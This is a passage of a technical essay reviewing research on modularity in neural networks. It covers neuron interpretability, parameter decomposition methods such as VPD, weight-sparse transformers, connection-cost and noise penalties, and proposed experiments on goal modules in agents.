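The second result is the most useful for the question of parts, because it concerns how the rest of the network uses the neuron. The first is easier to get, since random text is rarely close to a neuron's subject. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

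Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic's fellows program examined two other reasons to stop using neurons as the unit of analysis. One was that representations seem to change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The other was that knowledge of a fact seems to be spread over many neurons. They found that it usually is, but the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact.

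A reply by inneratom-ai included the kind of control that is missing for VPD. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialized blocks of neurons. Neurons in such blocks look very selective, but the router has already sorted the tokens they receive. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, in two other models, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and expects that the result could be different.

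### What this means for the decision to leave neurons

Polysemanticity now looks like a much weaker reason to give up on MLP neurons in modern language models, though it may have been a better one in 2022. Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 partly to its architecture, so researchers who worked on older networks could have accurately described the neurons they saw but mistakenly expected to find similar ones in every network.

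Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models near full capacity to fit extra features into the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not into MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. Linsefors, a coauthor of the VPD paper, gives as one reason that VPD found fewer MLP subcomponents than there are neurons.

In layer 1 of VPD's language model, 386 of the 848 subcomponents in use belong to the attention matrices, which leaves only 462 for an MLP with 3,072 neurons. This fits Linsefors's view, though VPD could also have missed some mechanisms. But the MLP has more than six neurons for every subcomponent, so either many neurons do very little or the typical subcomponent involves several of them. The result therefore doesn't quite show that the neuron is the basic part.

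The 2022 team also needed its units to be good nodes for a graph whose groups would be modules, and a neuron with a clear meaning may not be one, because it can still exchange information with thousands of others. The 2026 findings don't show that neurons fall into groups, but they do make the original plan worth trying again on a modern network, with a measure based on interventions instead of the size of the weights. Attention would still need a different approach, since VPD found single behaviors there that are spread over several heads.

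### How sparse transformers are

All of this depends on how much of a network is active at once. A reader of the VPD announcement doubted that transformers are very sparse and wondered whether any method built on sparsity could overcome this problem.

The neuron measurements give this doubt some support. Even the largest Gemma 3 model needed more than a fifth of its neurons on each token to keep the loss nearly unchanged. The mixture-of-experts model from Goodfire's study needed 12% of its active neurons when inneratom-ai counted the block that is always switched on and ranked all the neurons together. VPD's figure is much lower, at 2.1% of subcomponents per token, but keeping only those subcomponents raises the loss by about 8.5%. The models and units differ, so these figures can't show which description is better. Still, much of VPD's sparsity seems to come from a choice to accept lower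 accuracy.

The weaker half of VPD's assumption, that networks use their parts unequally, has better support. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that importance is a matter of degree, and suggest that future versions predict where each subcomponent falls on that scale. One decomposition could then give a short, rough account of an output or a long, accurate one. This would fit the evidence better than a sharp line between used and unused parts, though it would make it harder to say how many parts a network has.

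The same reader would not have been surprised if small transformers had satisfying sparse explanations, because the world they model probably has one. Bushnaq and colleagues have one result that points this way. They also decomposed a two-layer model trained only on simple stories, and found its components and circuits cleaner than those of the four-layer model trained on varied text and code.

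## Why modules arise, a question the successors set aside

The 2022 team wanted to know what makes a network modular. The three parameter decomposition papers look for parts in a network that is already trained. None of them varies the training to learn which conditions produce parts.

The successors discuss why modules arise only in passing. When Braun and colleagues introduced APD, they saw two ways forward, which were to improve decomposition methods or to design architectures that are easier to decompose, such as mixtures of many experts that each span several layers. They left the second for later. Bushnaq and colleagues ended the SPD paper with one sentence suggesting that its principles may help to train networks that come already decomposed. They come closest to studying causes in the VPD paper, where they suggest writing each gradient update as a combination of subcomponents. This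 could show which parts a training step strengthens, weakens or adds, and so when parts form, but not yet why.

None of the three papers explains why it leaves the causes aside. The researchers do write in the VPD paper's conclusion that people need to understand networks through their parameters before they can design ones with more of the qualities they want. This hints that understanding networks comes first and studying the causes of modules comes second.

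### The experiments the 2022 team proposed

In June 2022 the team published a list of ten experiments and invited other people to run them. The team had several theories but few results, because only one member was coding experiments. Some of the experiments were about measuring modularity, and the rest were mostly about its causes.

Few people seem to have taken up the invitation. LessWrong's list of posts on the subject, *Modularity*, includes the proposal and two later posts on modularity in language models, but none of the titles mentions results from the ten experiments. Nobody seems to have published a test of randomly varying goals under gradient descent, or a replication of Kashtan and Alon's logic-circuit experiment.

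One reader did try the first experiment and described the result in a comment. The reader trained small networks on pairs of handwritten digits, x and y, placed side by side. Some networks always had to output x + y. Others had to output ax + by, where a and b were random nonzero integers from −8 to 8 that changed every 10 epochs (passes through the data). All the networks trained for 100 epochs, and those with the changing task spent the last 10 on x + y.

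A modular network would read the two digits separately, so changing one digit should leave much of the network undisturbed. The reader therefore kept one digit fixed, swapped the other, and compared the activations v and w before and after:

score = |v − w| / √(|v||w|).

The average was about 0.68 over four random seeds with the fixed goal, and about 0.55 over roughly four runs with the varying goal. Once or twice, a network with the varying goal failed to learn anything. The reader concluded that varying goals have some effect, but was unhappy with the measure and didn't know whether a drop of about 20% was large.

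The doubts about the measure were justified. Suppose a layer has one neuron for each digit, with activations (3, 4), and swapping the first digit changes them to (0, 4). The layer is perfectly modular, but its score is 3/√(5 × 4) ≈ 0.67, about the same as the scores of the fixed-goal networks. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (4.95, 0.71) and (2.83, 2.83). Both neurons then respond to the first digit, but the score is still 0.67, because a rotation preserves lengths and distances. The score can also fall just because the activations have a larger constant part. So the result is a weak hint in favor of varying goals.

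Another proposal was to measure how modular networks are before training. Filan and colleagues had already done some of this, and found that trained networks are often more clusterable than randomly initialized ones. In an earlier test, they trained networks on random labels for 1,000 epochs instead of 20. The networks never learned the labels, and the extra training didn't make them more clusterable.

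The team also wondered whether modularity simply appears as networks grow, and suggested measuring it in a series of increasingly large image networks. Nobody seems to have done this. The neuron counts from the Gemma 3 models don't settle the question, because a small share of neurons can be active without forming groups.

### Charging for long connections

Connection costs have received much more attention, but from researchers outside this group. The 2022 team had suggested giving each neuron a position and penalizing connections between distant neurons. It also wanted to compare this with a penalty that ignores distance.

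Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, did almost exactly this, with the brain as their inspiration. They noted that an ordinary network has no reason to put related neurons together, because its loss stays the same if one shuffles the neurons within a layer. In a brain, long connections take up energy and space. Their method, *brain-inspired modular training*, places the neurons in a plane and minimizes

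prediction error + λ Σ (A|x − x′| + y)|w|,

where w is a weight, x and x′ are the positions of the two neurons within their layers, y is the distance between layers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Biases add a similar term.) With A = 0, distance within the layer doesn't matter and the penalty is an ordinary L1 penalty. Every 200 steps or so, the method also swaps neurons within a layer if this shortens the connections. A swap moves a neuron together with its weights, so the network still computes the same function.

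In one test, the network had to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, which share no inputs, and it split into two separate modules, one for each formula. On a regression problem used to compare the penalties, the flat penalty produced a fairly sparse but non-modular network, while the distance penalty with swapping produced two parallel modules and a lower test loss. This is some evidence that distance matters, not just the total amount of connection.

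They also tried a task with serial subtasks, another item on the 2022 list. To compute √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), a network should first find the sum under the root. In the trained network, the only active neuron in the third layer closely tracked this sum. But the goal was fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether varying goals would produce serial modules.

Liu and colleagues describe the cost in performance as absent or modest:

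| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | Brain-inspired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Three formulas with shared terms | loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Formula with two serial steps | loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Modular addition | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST digits | accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

That is fair for the last two rows, but the loss rose almost eightfold in the second row and about elevenfold in the third. The losses are still small in absolute terms.

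The network for modular addition had three visible modules. The Local Interaction Basis had found reasonably clear modules in only one of five networks trained on a similar task. Removing any one of the three modules reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so the network needed all three at once. A method that looks for parts used on different inputs, like VPD, might return them as one component.

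### Transformers with most weights set to zero

One can also limit the number of connections directly. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also limited activations at certain points in the model, keeping only a quarter of them at each point.

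To test whether this made the models easier to decompose, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else held at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss.

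The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes the two kinds, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the string. Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and mislead the model. Long lists did mislead it, and they also misled ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence than a circuit's small size alone, especially since VPD's results suggest that small circuits can leave out parts that matter.

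But these circuits needn't be modules. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections in total, of which the circuit uses only nine and the other 32 lead elsewhere. If we count connections, these components interact more with the rest of the network than with each other. Limiting the number of connections made the circuits short enough to read, but didn't necessarily isolate them.

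When Gao and colleagues made a model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became more capable and easier to interpret. The larger model has fewer connections per neuron and more possible places for them. This shows that size helps under a strict limit on connections, but it is only weak evidence about networks without one.

Gao and colleagues describe their sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two at each layer, so that they can use the sparse model to help explain the ordinary one.

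*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights. It presents evidence that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. The study treats sparse models as a testbed for weight-based methods while researchers look for a good way to divide the parameters of ordinary models, which is the aim of parameter decomposition.

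### Noise inside the network

The 2022 team proposed testing its idea about noisy inputs by adding fresh random noise to the images and labels each time the network processed them. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) tested a related idea in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, with the noise in the neurons instead.

Their networks had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and took four independent numbers as input. Each of the four outputs was a different nonlinear function of one input, so an ideal network would consist of four separate modules. During training, they added noise to each neuron's activation h, with variance proportional to |h|ᵅ. At α = 0 the noise is the same size for every neuron (additive noise), and at α = 1 or 2 it grows with the activation.

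The networks became modular at α = 1 and α = 2. They didn't become modular without noise or with additive noise. A network without nonlinear functions also stayed non-modular, even at α = 2.

In a network with one hidden layer, the noise raises the squared error on average by

σ² Σ W²|h|ᵅ,

where σ sets the noise level and the sum runs over the weights W from the hidden neurons to the outputs. At α = 0 this is an ordinary penalty on squared weights. Qian and colleagues point out that such a penalty doesn't change when one rotates the hidden activations, so mixing the signals costs nothing.

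A simple example shows why mixing costs more at higher α. Let two independent signals range evenly from −2 to 2, and let two ReLU neurons pass them on. ReLU destroys negative values, so each neuron needs a bias to keep its input positive. If each neuron carries one signal, a bias of 2 is enough. If one neuron carries the sum of the signals divided by √2 and the other carries the difference divided by √2, each needs a bias of 2√2, which makes the activations larger. In units of σ², the added error is:

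| Noise | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| α = 1 | 4 | 5.7 |
| α = 2 | 10.7 | 18.7 |

Without ReLU, no bias is needed, and at α = 2 both arrangements add the same error, about 2.7. This is consistent with the linear network not becoming modular.

This may also help explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' pruned digit networks more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies. Dropout noise grows with the activation, like the noise at α = 2.

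Qian and colleagues found that adding the penalty directly to the loss, without any noise, also works. But the training data required grows exponentially with the number of independent subtasks, and stronger noise makes the networks less accurate as well as more modular. So noise inside the network can cause modularity under gradient descent, at least on small tasks designed to be separable. The original proposal about noisy inputs remains untested.

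The networks trained without noise mixed the signals even though their task required no communication between modules. This is some evidence against the 2024 argument that degeneracy alone should bias training toward modules. The evidence is indirect, because nobody compared the learning coefficients of the modular and mixed solutions.

### The search for a goal module

The experiment closest to the 2022 team's idea of a goal module is in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* by Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025). They trained agents by reinforcement learning to move around small grids and adapted the method of Liu and colleagues to the network that chooses the agents' actions. Their logarithmic penalty penalizes two weak connections more than one strong connection of the same total weight, much as in the logarithmic rule of 2024.

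The agents developed a separate module for each axis of movement. To check what the modules did, the researchers disabled them one at a time by setting all their parameters to −50. In one network, disabling a module reduced up and down moves by 95%. In a network with a weaker penalty, disabling one module reduced moves along its axis by 91%, but disabling the other reduced moves along its axis by only 42%.

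By the time modules appeared, the agents' success rate had fallen by about 11% to 13% on average in two games with moving obstacles, but by only 0.8% in a game where the agent had to reach one of two keys. The networks also had at least about 90% fewer parameters.

Only the game with keys bears on goals, because the correct key varies. No goal module appeared, and the information about which key to reach fed directly into both navigation modules, however strong the penalty was. But the agent received this information as an input, so it didn't have to store a goal in its weights. In the 2022 proposal for digits, the network had to learn a and b from the loss alone, and an agent trained that way would have to store its objective in its weights. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out the kind of goal module the team had in mind.

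Nobody seems to have used parameter decomposition to look for one. The APD, SPD and VPD papers decompose toy networks and language models, although Sharkey and Braun had started in 2021 with an agent that plays CoinRun. For future work, Bushnaq and colleagues mention vision, multimodal and biological models, but not agents.

They do suggest decomposing the difference between a network's weights before and after fine-tuning, which would suit this problem. One could train an agent on one objective, fine-tune it on another that needs the same skills, and decompose the change in weights. If a few subcomponents accounted for the whole change in behavior, and swapping them between the two agents swapped their objectives, that would be good evidence of a goal module. It would also match the 2022 definition of a modular change, in which the solutions to two tasks differ only within one module.

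### Whether the question can wait

Understanding one particular network doesn't require knowing why its parts formed. The edits to emoticons and Python import lines worked without any theory of why modules arise. Such a theory could also have misled the people designing the methods, since the 2022 team failed to reproduce the main evidence for the leading theory. If a network has no separable parts, a good decomposition method should reveal this by needing most of the pieces on every input or by reproducing the output badly.

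But this information comes late and applies to only one network. We can't infer from VPD's success on a model with 67 million parameters that a much larger model, or one trained mainly by reinforcement learning, will decompose as well. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 shows how much a change of architecture can matter, and researchers who had studied only the original model's neurons could hardly have predicted the result. The next change in architecture or training could just as well make networks harder to decompose. Without a theory of why modules arise, researchers would find out only after training the network and decomposing it.

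A theory could also show how to get separable networks without the drawbacks of the known methods. Weight-sparse transformers are inefficient, adding noise requires a lot of data, and the evidence for distance penalties comes mostly from small tasks.

Working on the parts first was reasonable because the causal experiments of 2022 lacked a good measure of modularity. That reason is weaker now that SPD can decompose small networks. One could repeat the digit experiment with many seeds, use SPD with the same penalties to decompose the networks trained on fixed and varying goals, and remove the subcomponents needed to read one digit. If removing them disturbed the reading of the other digit less in the networks trained on varying goals, that would be much better evidence for the theory than the drop from 0.68 to 0.55.
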